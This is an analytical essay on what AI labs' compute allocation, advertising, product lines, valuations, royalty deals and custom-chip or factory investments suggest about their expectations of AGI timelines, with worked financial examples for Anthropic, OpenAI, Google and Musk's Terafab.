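Research's share of compute rose from about half to two-thirds, which is close to the opposite of what Amodei's account of demand would suggest. Revenue rose 14-fold, and Anthropic had not bought enough compute for growth that fast, so serving customers should have taken chips away from research. Anthropic could still give research a larger share because each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue, up from $1.14 a year earlier.

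If Anthropic had kept 44% of its compute for paying customers, it would have had another $1.5 billion of compute for them. At $6.84 earned per dollar of compute, that could have brought in about $10.5 billion more in six months, provided enough customers would pay the same prices. That is a lot to give up for a company that earned $16.3 billion.

The formula shows roughly how much Anthropic must value research to make that choice. Multiplying $6.84 by the $5.93 billion of research compute puts *A* at about $41 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The split would therefore make sense if managers thought 2.72 times as much research over those six months would raise the company's value by about 4%. They could easily believe that without expecting AGI by 2029, although some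 of the investors who set the valuation may have been betting on AGI.

Figures for the third quarter give Anthropic's total compute spending but not how it was divided among training, research and customers. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, which may reflect higher compute prices rather than a further move towards research. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that about half of the quarter's compute bill went on short-term capacity, which costs more. If Anthropic paid about 50% above its long-term prices for this capacity, and had bought none in the second quarter, the premium would account for the whole fall.

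### What OpenAI's accounts leave out

By Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, OpenAI used roughly 70% of its compute for research and training, a slightly larger share than Anthropic did in early 2026. OpenAI's serving costs, number of free users and supply of chips differed from Anthropic's, so the similar shares don't show that the two labs have the same view of AGI.

OpenAI's later accounts don't show whether it has kept to that division. Cape Fear Advisors describe a 2025 financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. It shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These totals don't separate research from serving users, so heavy research, a large free service or too much unused capacity could each explain the loss.

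Google and Meta would be harder to compare even with complete figures, because they can also use their AI research chips to select advertisements and recommend videos.

### Why it matters whether customers are waiting

A research share of 70% is uninformative if the lab has no other use for the chips. Suppose customers in Amodei's example wanted only $90 billion of service. Serving them would take $30 billion of compute, and the lab could use the other $70 billion for research without losing any sales. If customers wanted $150 billion of service, the same 70% share would cost the lab $60 billion of revenue.

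Anthropic appears to have been giving up sales. It said in its filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute (quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*). It could lose fewer sales by renting more short-term capacity, as it did in the third quarter. When such capacity is available, protecting research costs only the higher price of the extra chips, which is probably far less than $6.84 per dollar of compute.

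Turning customers away should cost a lab more if it expects AGI to take longer. Sacra reports that by September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A lab that expects a decade of steady sales could lose years of such growth when a customer signs with a rival, while one that expects AGI by 2029 has fewer years of ordinary revenue at stake. The difference is smaller if all the labs are short of compute, since the customer may have nowhere better to go.

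Anthropic's pricing suggests that it cares about keeping customers. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. A lab trying to earn as much as possible from a limited number of chips would normally keep its prices high while customers were waiting. But the newer models were cheaper to run, so Anthropic could charge less per task without necessarily earning less per chip.

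### Other reasons for a high research share

Cheaper inference looks like a simple explanation for the change at Anthropic. Spending on compute fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic attributes much of the drop to more efficient models, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. If a lab can already serve everyone who wants to pay, better efficiency leaves more chips for research, so the research share rises even if the lab's beliefs about AGI timelines haven't changed.

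That works less well when customers are waiting. Cheaper inference then lets each chip earn more by serving them, so the lab should move compute away from research unless research has become more valuable too. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving compute rose sixfold, and its total compute nearly fourfold. For the formula to produce the observed shares, *A* must have grown about thirtyfold in a year, or twice as fast as revenue. Either Anthropic came to value research much more highly relative to its sales, or demand grew too quickly for the company to move chips from research to customers in time.

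Competition could have made research more valuable. Zvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Revenue grew 47% that quarter. At the previous quarter's rate of 144%, it would have reached $28 billion instead of $17 billion. Nobody could expect that rate to continue, and a lack of chips also held back sales. Still, even a lab that doesn't believe in AGI can see that falling behind can cost it billions of dollars within months. Anthropic's plan to have AI build better AI also has a commercial purpose, since the company thinks it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

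The research figure also includes the compute that Anthropic's staff use when they run Claude. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Some of that work may be ordinary product development, but there would have to be a lot of it to explain the split. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees used $5,000 of compute a month, the cost over six months would be $159 million, less than 3% of the research figure. Agents that run experiments day and night could use far more, but they would be doing the kind of research that someone who expects AGI soon would want.

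Anthropic's split is therefore slightly more likely if its managers expect AGI soon. Suppose that 60% of managers who expect AGI soon would have divided the compute this way in Anthropic's position, compared with 45% of those who don't. An observer who began with a 30% chance that Anthropic's managers expect AGI soon should then raise it to about 36%.

### A division that would be hard to explain otherwise

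A lab would provide much better evidence if it kept its best model for its own research instead of selling it. Suppose a lab finishes a model clearly ahead of every rival's, then spends a year using it and 90% of its chips for AI research while customers who would pay high prices wait. With the figures in Amodei's example, the lab would earn $30 billion, pay $100 billion for compute and have to cover the difference from its cash.

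A lab that expected steady scaling would have little reason to reserve its best model for internal research. The model would already be the best product, so competition would push the lab to sell it, and withholding it would lose customers the lab hoped to keep for a decade. A lab that expected AGI soon might accept those losses if the model could speed up research enough to bring AGI within reach.

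An observer would still have to rule out safety as the reason the lab held the model back. Sacra notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and sells the same underlying model more widely as Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. A lab that withheld a model only because it was dangerous could still use its chips to serve older models to customers. If it moved those chips to research instead, safety alone would not explain the decision well.

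## Advertising, shopping and other product lines at AI labs

A lab that cares mainly about reaching AGI should be choosy about which products it builds. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and some observers took this as a sign that it did not really expect AGI soon. Their argument has three premises:

1. AGI would earn so much that advertising revenue would hardly matter.
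2. An advertising business uses up scarce staff and users' trust, and takes years to pay off.
3. A lab that expected AGI within a few years would therefore not bother to build one.

### What Hassabis said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a version of this argument in Davos that month. His exact words are in the transcript of a live interview, Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. The recording, Big Technology Podcast's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026), came out on 21 January.

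Kantrowitz repeated a social media joke that "these people" were nowhere close to AGI if their business model was advertising. Hassabis replied, "I think those are tells." He mentioned Sam Altman and others who claimed AGI was around the corner, and asked, "why would you bother with ads then?" He called this a reasonable question, which is milder than saying that ads prove anything.

Hassabis also suggested an ordinary explanation to another interviewer that week: "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue" (Heath, 2026). He competes with OpenAI, so he had some interest in casting doubt on its claims about AGI.

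Hassabis's definition of AGI also matters. He means a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and he would add physical skills. In January he thought this was five to ten years away. By May he expected it around 2030 and considered 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Someone with a looser definition could expect "AGI" in 2027 and still expect to need advertising revenue in 2028.

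### How OpenAI's advertising business grew

Altman had once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). On 16 January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a US test of ads below answers for users on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans would stay ad-free.

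OpenAI said it was introducing ads so that more people could use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. It began testing them on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the cheaper plans need a lot of infrastructure, which ads help to fund. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's advertising business reached $100 million in annualised revenue in under two months and $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, ads were running or launching in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*).

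OpenAI's targets are much higher. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The August pace was well short of the 2026 target. Even if ads had earned $1 billion a year since the test began, OpenAI would still have needed $1.9 billion in the last four months of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $6 billion.

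The 2030 target is based on 2.75 billion weekly users, which works out to about $36 per user. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so ads were bringing in less than $1 a year per user.

### Whether the money matters before AGI

The first premise is plausible, but it concerns revenue after AGI, and OpenAI has to pay for its chips before then. The table compares OpenAI's advertising income with three measures of its compute costs: its 2025 payments to Microsoft, and the total and yearly average from its July projection for 2026 to 2030.

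| Advertising income | Compute costs | Ads as a share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year, the August 2026 pace | Nearly $17 billion paid to Microsoft in 2025 | 6% |
| $191.5 billion, the targets for 2026–2030 combined | $856 billion over the same years | 22% |
| $100 billion, the target for 2030 | $171 billion, the average year | 58% |

The last share is probably too high, because OpenAI's compute bill for 2030 should be well above the five-year average. Current ad income pays for very little of the compute, but it would pay for a large part if OpenAI met its targets.

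OpenAI also projected a cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). If that projection included the advertising targets, removing the ads could raise the deficit to as much as $470 billion, minus what OpenAI would save by not selling and showing them.

A lab certain of AGI in 2029 would still want that income in 2027 and 2028, but it would care less about the $100 billion planned for 2030, which is more than half of the five-year total.

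Ads can also help to raise money. Axios describes OpenAI as trying to convince investors, including potential backers of a stock-market listing, that it has several sources of revenue that can grow with its spending on compute. The forecast of ad revenue may help OpenAI raise more money in 2026 than the ads themselves bring in.

OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so only about one user in twenty pays. A lab that expected AGI soon could shrink its free service and give the chips to researchers. OpenAI has chosen to keep the free service and fund it with ads. Benji Shomair, its vice-president of monetisation, said that its mission of bringing AGI's benefits to everyone "actually requires" an advertising business (AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*). His job gives him a reason to favour this argument, but it is at least consistent with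 expecting AGI soon.

### Whether ads use up staff and trust

The claim that ads take years to pay off looks weaker after 2026. In January, Digiday's *Bold Call* noted that OpenAI had no known advertising chief, no mature advertising technology and no system for businesses to buy ads themselves. OpenAI launched that system in May, and its ad revenue reached an annual pace of $1 billion in August. If the ad business employed 500 people at $1 million a year each, an invented figure, their pay would equal half that revenue.

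The staff working on these products may also not be the ones a lab needs for AGI. Shomair, for example, helped build Meta's advertising business before he joined OpenAI in December 2025. Most people with that background would not otherwise be doing frontier AI research.

The separation isn't complete, though. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* explains that a dedicated language model reads the conversation, searches for suitable ads and enters them in an auction. The ad system uses different models and code from those that write ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI separates them so that ads can't influence answers, so we can't infer much from this about who built them. The ad system still needs chips and engineers who understand language models. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* quotes an OpenAI engineering lead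 as saying the work involved "a lot of novelty".

Ads would be much stronger evidence that a lab expects long timelines if they took important people away from research. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth $3 trillion and that moving a few leading researchers to advertising lowers a lab's chance of being first by one percentage point. The expected loss would be $30 billion, more than twice what OpenAI hopes to earn from ads in 2026 and 2027 combined. Someone who expects AGI soon should refuse that trade. But nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that it moved such people to advertising.

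Advertising can reduce users' trust in an assistant. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that people need to be confident that an assistant is working in their interests, and that advertising could confuse them about why it recommends something. OpenAI said in March that its measures of consumer trust had not changed since the test began, but a gradual loss of trust might not show up within two months.

A slow loss of public trust, like turning customers away, should worry a lab that doubts AGI is near more than one that expects it soon. The lab that expects AGI soon therefore has more reason to take the money now. But it might still want the public's trust when AGI arrives, especially if it hopes governments will leave it in control of the technology. On balance, the loss of trust isn't clear evidence for either expectation.

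### Why Anthropic and Google chose differently

Anthropic used a Super Bowl commercial to promise that Claude would stay free of ads. AdExchanger reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that daily active users rose 11% after the game. The promise was therefore good marketing, whether or not it is evidence about AGI.

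The promise was also cheap, because free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was over $16 billion. Anthropic had little need for advertisers to pay for its free users, so it could easily have made the same promise if it had expected AGI in 2040.

Hassabis said that Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, but in the longer version of the interview, which Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, he said the company was still brainstorming about how to approach advertising. Google already shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Its advertising business is worth $265 billion a year, according to Goldman (2026) in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Google can therefore afford to keep Gemini free of ads while it watches what happens to OpenAI.

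AI labs' stated timelines don't predict these choices. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* notes that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic had said AGI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, yet only OpenAI was adding ads. Hassabis had the longest timeline of the three and saw no hurry to put ads in his company's assistant. A lab's number of free users and need for cash explain its decision about ads much better.

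### Shopping and video

OpenAI has retreated from two other consumer products. In September 2025 it launched a checkout that let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT. By November 2026 it was offering "business agents", chatbots that answer questions on a brand's behalf. The agents send shoppers to the brand's own site to pay, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*. Brands can have an agent for free, or pay to promote it as an ad.

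OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, in September 2025 and announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. The Daily Upside wrote that the news of OpenAI's $100 million in advertising revenue came at the end of "a week of waving white flags" at the company.

If the launches are evidence against short timelines, the withdrawals are evidence for them, but both are weak evidence. Generating video uses a lot of compute, so closing a video app frees chips that a lab racing to AGI would want for research. But the lab could also use those chips for programming tools that customers pay more for. A company may drop a checkout because few people use it or because shops prefer to handle payment themselves.

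### How much revenue the labs' valuations need

Ad revenue looks small compared with what investors are paying for the labs. Peterson used OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion to calculate the revenue each would need in ten years to justify its valuation. In his main case, he assumes that investors require a return of 15% a year, that the share of revenue left as cash after all costs and investment rises from −10% to 25% over the ten years, and that cash then grows by 2% a year forever.

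| Case | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 10% return, 40% of revenue left as cash | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |
| Main case, with valuations of $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | $2.25 trillion | $3.12 trillion | $5.37 trillion |

The second case needs revenue to grow by 31% a year at OpenAI and 23% at Anthropic, which people who expect steady scaling could believe. The third is much harder to believe without something like AGI. If the whole world spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036, the two labs would need 107% of it. Anthropic's valuation still passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Investors may expect AGI, accept a return lower than 15%, or be paying too much.

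About three-quarters of the value in the main case comes from cash that arrives after year ten. OpenAI would have $330 billion of cash flow in year ten. The later cash flows would then be worth

$330 billion × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02) ≈ $2.6 trillion

At 15% a year, $2.6 trillion in ten years' time is worth about $640 billion today, which is 75% of $852 billion.

The three-quarters figure comes from Peterson's assumption that revenue grows smoothly for ten years, so it doesn't show that investors are betting on the late 2030s or that they don't expect AGI to transform the economy by 2029. An investor who expected AGI to bring in huge sums by 2030 could pay the same price while expecting far more of the value to arrive early. Peterson says he cannot establish what investors expected.

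By his figures, the $100 billion target for ad revenue in 2030 is 29% of the revenue OpenAI needs in the second case, but only 8% in the main case. Selling 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in less, at $52.8 billion. Ads could therefore become an important business under steady scaling, and under either expectation they could help OpenAI survive until the years that account for most of its value.

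### Taking a share of what AI discovers

A lab can also diversify in the opposite direction, by owning part of the drugs, materials or robots that its models help to create. This pays most if AI becomes very capable. If a model helps a drug company find a medicine, the lab might receive only its usual usage fee, or it might negotiate a royalty on sales, payments when the drug passes certain trials, or shares in the business.

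Suppose a drug company offers an AI lab either $6 million now or a 5% royalty on a drug's sales. If the drug works, sales will total $2 billion and arrive in ten years. The lab requires a 15% annual return. A manager who thinks AI will improve slowly gives the drug a 10% chance of working, so the expected royalty is $10 million, worth about $2.5 million today, and the manager takes the fee. A manager who expects AI to become extremely good at biology gives the drug a 40% chance, which makes the royalty worth about $9.9 million today, so this manager takes the royalty.

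The choice depends more on how capable the lab thinks AI will become than on when. Labs that expect AGI might still avoid the royalty if they doubt that contracts signed in 2026 will matter much afterwards. A specialised system well short of AGI could be enough to find drugs, so even labs that doubt AGI is coming might accept the royalty.

Two days after the advertising announcement, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed making money from scientific work through licensing, intellectual-property agreements and prices based on results. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo, GPT-5 proposed experiments that cut the production cost of one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but the companies haven't disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. Anthropic has reportedly bought a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio, which would give it a more direct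 claim on any discoveries made there.

Robotics shows why a lab may struggle to get any share. The robot maker Figure stopped working with OpenAI in 2025 and developed its own models because it needed AI designed for its robots.

The labs have also invested in ordinary services. OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings, whose businesses offer accounting and IT services, and controls a company that installs AI for customers. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers to do similar work by the end of 2027. At $10,000 per engineer, the training could easily repay its cost within about two years, so it could make sense even if Anthropic expected AGI to take over that work by 2029.

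### How far each decision should move an observer

The percentages below are rough judgements. In each case the observer starts with a 30% chance that the lab expects AGI soon.

| Product decision | Believers who would do it | Doubters who would do it | New chance that the lab is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ads with a billion users and a large cash deficit | 60% | 75% | 26% |
| Refuse ads with few free users to pay for | 80% | 75% | 31% |
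| Take a share of future discoveries instead of a good fee | 30% | 15% | 46% |
| Move leading researchers to advertising for several years | 5% | 20% | 10% |

Hassabis's question justifies a small adjustment for OpenAI and almost none for Anthropic. The third row would be stronger evidence, but the labs' public deals don't show that either lab has given up a good fee in exchange for a royalty. The fourth row describes the kind of advertising business that the original argument depends on, and it would be most convincing at a lab that already had enough cash to last until 2029 without ads.

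## Custom chips and chip factories

OpenAI's advertising was earning money within weeks, but a company that designs its own AI chip waits years for any return, and one that builds a chip factory waits even longer. A company that expects AGI in two years seems to have little reason to start either. But designing a chip costs so little compared with what AI companies spend on computing that nearly all of them can justify it. A factory is expensive enough to be a real bet, although it's unclear whether AGI would make it more or less valuable.

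### From a first design to a working chip

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code and test them in simulation. According to SiliconANGLE, they can then get more detailed measurements by loading the design onto an FPGA, a chip that imitates other chips. They send the finished design to a manufacturer, a step known as *tape-out*. The manufacturer makes a few samples, called first silicon, and the engineers check them for faults. If they find serious ones, they have to correct the design and wait for new samples. After volume production starts, the chips still need boards, racks and a data centre.

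A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Industry sources cited in NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers* say designing an advanced AI chip costs about $500 million.

OpenAI and Broadcom worked faster on Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI (2026) puts the time from initial design to tape-out at nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. OpenAI says in a later post that it first used its models on the design in early 2025, so the nine-month figure may leave out the preparatory work.

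On either count, tape-out came around autumn 2025. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Even this unusually fast programme took about two and a half years to reach first use.

### How long a factory takes

A cutting-edge processor factory can take three or more years to build in the United States, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. Epoch AI estimated four to five years for a new advanced factory. The owner also needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and come only from the Dutch company ASML.

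The table assumes that a chip enters service about a year after tape-out, as Jalapeño did.

| | Chip design | Advanced factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $0.5 billion, before volume production | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Time to first use | 2.5 years at OpenAI's pace, 3–4 years at the usual one | 3–5 years |
| First use if work began in October 2026 | Spring 2029 to late 2030 | Late 2029 to late 2031 |

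If AGI arrives by late 2029, a company that starts either project now will get most of the benefit afterwards.

### When each one pays

In an invented example, one company spends $1 billion on a chip programme. From year three, the chip saves it 30% of the $10 billion a year it spends on computing equipment, or $3 billion a year, until better chips overtake the design at the end of year five. Another company spends $50 billion on a factory that starts producing in year four and brings in $16 billion a year, after running costs, for ten years.

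The chip programme recovers its cost four months into year three, and the factory early in year seven. The next table shows the gain or loss in today's money if both companies pay at the start and require a 15% return. In the AGI rows, AGI arrives after two years.

| What happens | Chip programme | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | +$4.2 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| AGI triples the first company's purchases and doubles the factory's income | +$14.5 billion | +$55.6 billion |
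| AGI designs better chips, which existing factories can make | −$1 billion | +$55.6 billion |
| AGI also invents better ways to make chips, and the factory closes after two years of production | −$1 billion | −$32.9 billion |
| AGI ends the race, and neither investment earns anything | −$1 billion | −$50 billion |

A company that expects steady growth should readily start the chip programme. A company that is sure of AGI in two years should also start it, provided it sees more than about a 6% chance of the second row. Both will probably design a chip, so an observer who sees a company do so learns almost nothing about its AGI timeline.

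The factory is a much closer decision. Under steady growth, a fall of just over 5% in its yearly income would wipe out the gain. For a company sure of AGI, whether to build depends on how AGI affects manufacturing. If the second and fourth rows are the only possibilities, the company should build if the second has more than about a 37% chance. Two companies that both expect AGI in 2028 could therefore make opposite choices.

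Some evidence already suggests that AI can make chip designs obsolete sooner. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the circuit area of two main parts of Jalapeño by 13% and 10%. In work with AMD, its models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in under five months. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, and a single burst of improvement may not be repeatable.

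If design kept moving at that pace, the chip in the example might stay competitive for 15 months instead of three years, but the programme would still gain $1.4 billion. The factory would lose nothing, since it could make the newer designs, and faster design work doesn't speed up factory construction or the delivery of EUV machines. So the factory is probably safer than the chip against the kind of AI progress seen so far. It is more exposed to a change in manufacturing itself, but nobody has yet seen AI bring one about.

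The table also leaves out what else the money could buy. By Jensen Huang's figures, $50 billion would pay for roughly one gigawatt of finished AI data centre, which could be running within two or three years. If a lab with limited funds thought research before 2029 would decide who built AGI, it should choose the data centre. Choosing the factory instead would be moderate evidence that it didn't expect AGI so soon.

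### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it would design 10 gigawatts of accelerators with Broadcom, which would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Nearly all of that capacity would arrive before the near-term deadline, which suits a lab that expects AGI soon but also any company with a billion users to serve.

OpenAI's reasons for developing its own chip are mostly commercial. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of building infrastructure for "the next decade of AI", but his company sells the chips and would benefit from a decade of orders.

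Jalapeño is an inference chip, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. A lab that cared only about reaching AGI first might have started with a training chip. But OpenAI's choice is only slight evidence of longer timelines, because a lab could also use inference chips to run AI systems that do research.

By December 2026, most of the 10 gigawatts was still only planned. OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips at a data centre leased from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, according to a report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. That is 3% of the total, though OpenAI was discussing other sites too. OpenAI may not bear all the risk, since The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* says Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips.

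An observer could learn more from the later generations. OpenAI is well into developing a second chip and has begun planning a third. The second is reportedly due in 2028, with yearly updates after that, according to HotHardware. On this schedule a third would arrive in 2029 and a fourth in 2030, so the fourth would be the first to arrive too late to do any work before the near-term deadline. Paying for its design in 2027 would suggest that OpenAI expected human-led chip design to still matter in the 2030s. The evidence would be weak, though, because half a billion dollars is a small price for keeping an experienced team together in case AGI is late.

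### Anthropic's first steps

Anthropic was considering its own chip by April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* that the company was discussing manufacturing with Samsung in July, but that the project was at an early stage and had no committed design. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was hiring a design team but gave no timeline. It said it wanted to develop chips and models together so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently at the scale customers required.

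Samsung may make a first run of about 200,000 AI chips for Anthropic, each drawing 1,300 watts, according to an unconfirmed report in DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir*. Together the chips would use about 260 megawatts, roughly a twentieth of the 5 gigawatts of Amazon chips that Anthropic has arranged to use. According to DonanımHaber, such projects usually produce millions of chips, and Anthropic is reportedly testing whether the new hardware is practical.

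If the project began with the hiring in August 2026 and moved as fast as OpenAI's, Anthropic would have its first chips in early 2029, about when Dario Amodei's one-to-three-year forecast for AI geniuses runs out. Funding the project is still consistent with that forecast. Amodei gave it roughly even odds, and the project's cost of half a billion dollars is only about five days of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, so he has good reason to prepare for being wrong.

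### Programmes that came before the AGI race

Google has used its own AI chips, the TPUs, since 2015. It now has versions for training and inference, and also supplies them to other companies. 조 reports in *앤스로픽 메모리 '직거래'…삼성·하이닉스 가격 협상력 ↑* that TPUs account for about 52% of Anthropic's main compute contracts, compared with 32% for Nvidia's chips and 14% for Amazon's Trainium. Wachter and Wachter write that Alphabet has agreed to supply several gigawatts of TPU hardware and will book most of the revenue in 2027.

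Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025 and promised more than four times the computing power of the previous version. Wachter and Wachter expect production of Trainium4 to begin in 2027. OpenAI's commitment to 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and Anthropic's commitment to 5 gigawatts also start to take effect that year. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as building custom chips to hedge against Nvidia's dominance.

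These programmes show that companies design their own chips for ordinary reasons. Google didn't need to expect AGI within three years to start designing chips in the 2010s, and both companies have kept funding new generations as AGI forecasts changed. Meta also designs AI chips, and the head of the French lab Mistral has said that his company is considering it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026). Analysts at Omdia expect custom chips to outsell GPUs by volume as soon as 2028, The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* reports. With so many companies designing custom chips, another company's decision to do so is very weak evidence of what it believes about AGI timelines.

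### What a custom chip saves

Nvidia has recently kept more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, so a customer that spends $10 billion with Nvidia pays over $7 billion more than the equipment costs to produce. The 30% saving in the example would recover less than half of that, which leaves room to pay Broadcom and the customer's own engineers.

The saving could be larger. Tan has said that early Jalapeño samples cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU, according to HotHardware. Shan and colleagues tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation and found that it ran several leading open models faster than every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. Their result makes Tan's claim more plausible, but a faster chip does not necessarily make inference cheaper.

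A custom chip does less to secure supply. Its owner no longer has to wait for Nvidia's products but still needs memory and a factory to make the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips, makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. High-bandwidth memory is scarce for everyone, and *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026) cites a forecast that its average price could rise by 121% in 2027.

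The bargaining power a customer gains by developing its own chip may be worth as much as the chip. If Nvidia charged the customer 5% less on $20 billion of purchases in a year to avoid losing orders, the customer would save $1 billion. That would pay for the programme in the example even if the customer never installed its own chip.

### The factories OpenAI decided against

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was seeking investment to expand the world's chip-making capacity, and that the project might need as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion. By October, according to Reuters, OpenAI had shelved its factory plans because of the cost and time involved, and was concentrating on chip design.

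A lab that expected AGI soon could easily make this choice, because the design might pay off before 2029 and new factories mostly wouldn't. But no lab could have raised trillions of dollars in 2024, whatever it believed, so the decision is only very slight evidence of short timelines. OpenAI has since looked to existing manufacturers. In autumn 2026, Altman travelled to South Korea and Taiwan and met the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK Group and TSMC, reportedly to discuss memory supplies and chip production.

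### Terafab

Elon Musk took the opposite course in March 2026, when he announced Terafab, a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX that would make processors and memory and package them in one building. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* quotes his reason: "We either build the TeraFab, or we don't have the chips". He estimated that the world was producing about 20 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year, around 2% of what his companies would eventually need.

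The cost of Terafab depends on how much of it Musk builds. The first phase, in Grimes County, Texas, is a $16.8 billion project on which work began in October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *SpaceX To Build USD 16.8 Billion Chip Plant In Texas* (2026). NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* reports that the planning documents allow for up to four phases at a total of $55 billion to $119 billion. The first phase is therefore 14% to 31% of the total, and Musk's companies could stop after building it.

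| Date | Target for Terafab |
|---|---|
| May or June 2027 | First test chip, at a research site in Austin |
| Third or fourth quarter of 2028 | Volume production |
| 2032 | One million wafers a month, 700,000 of them for memory |

Musk called the 2028 date "very aggressive" and said only that it was possible. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, he didn't answer directly. If a factory takes four to five years to build, as Epoch AI estimates, one begun in October 2026 would open between late 2030 and late 2031.

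Terafab gave equipment suppliers the 2032 target, according to a Nikkei report relayed in *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). Samsung, the largest maker of ordinary computer memory, can process about 650,000 to 700,000 memory wafers a month, so Terafab would have to match that capacity within six years. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* gives a later date for the target. A figure given to suppliers is also not an order, and Musk has often missed his own deadlines.

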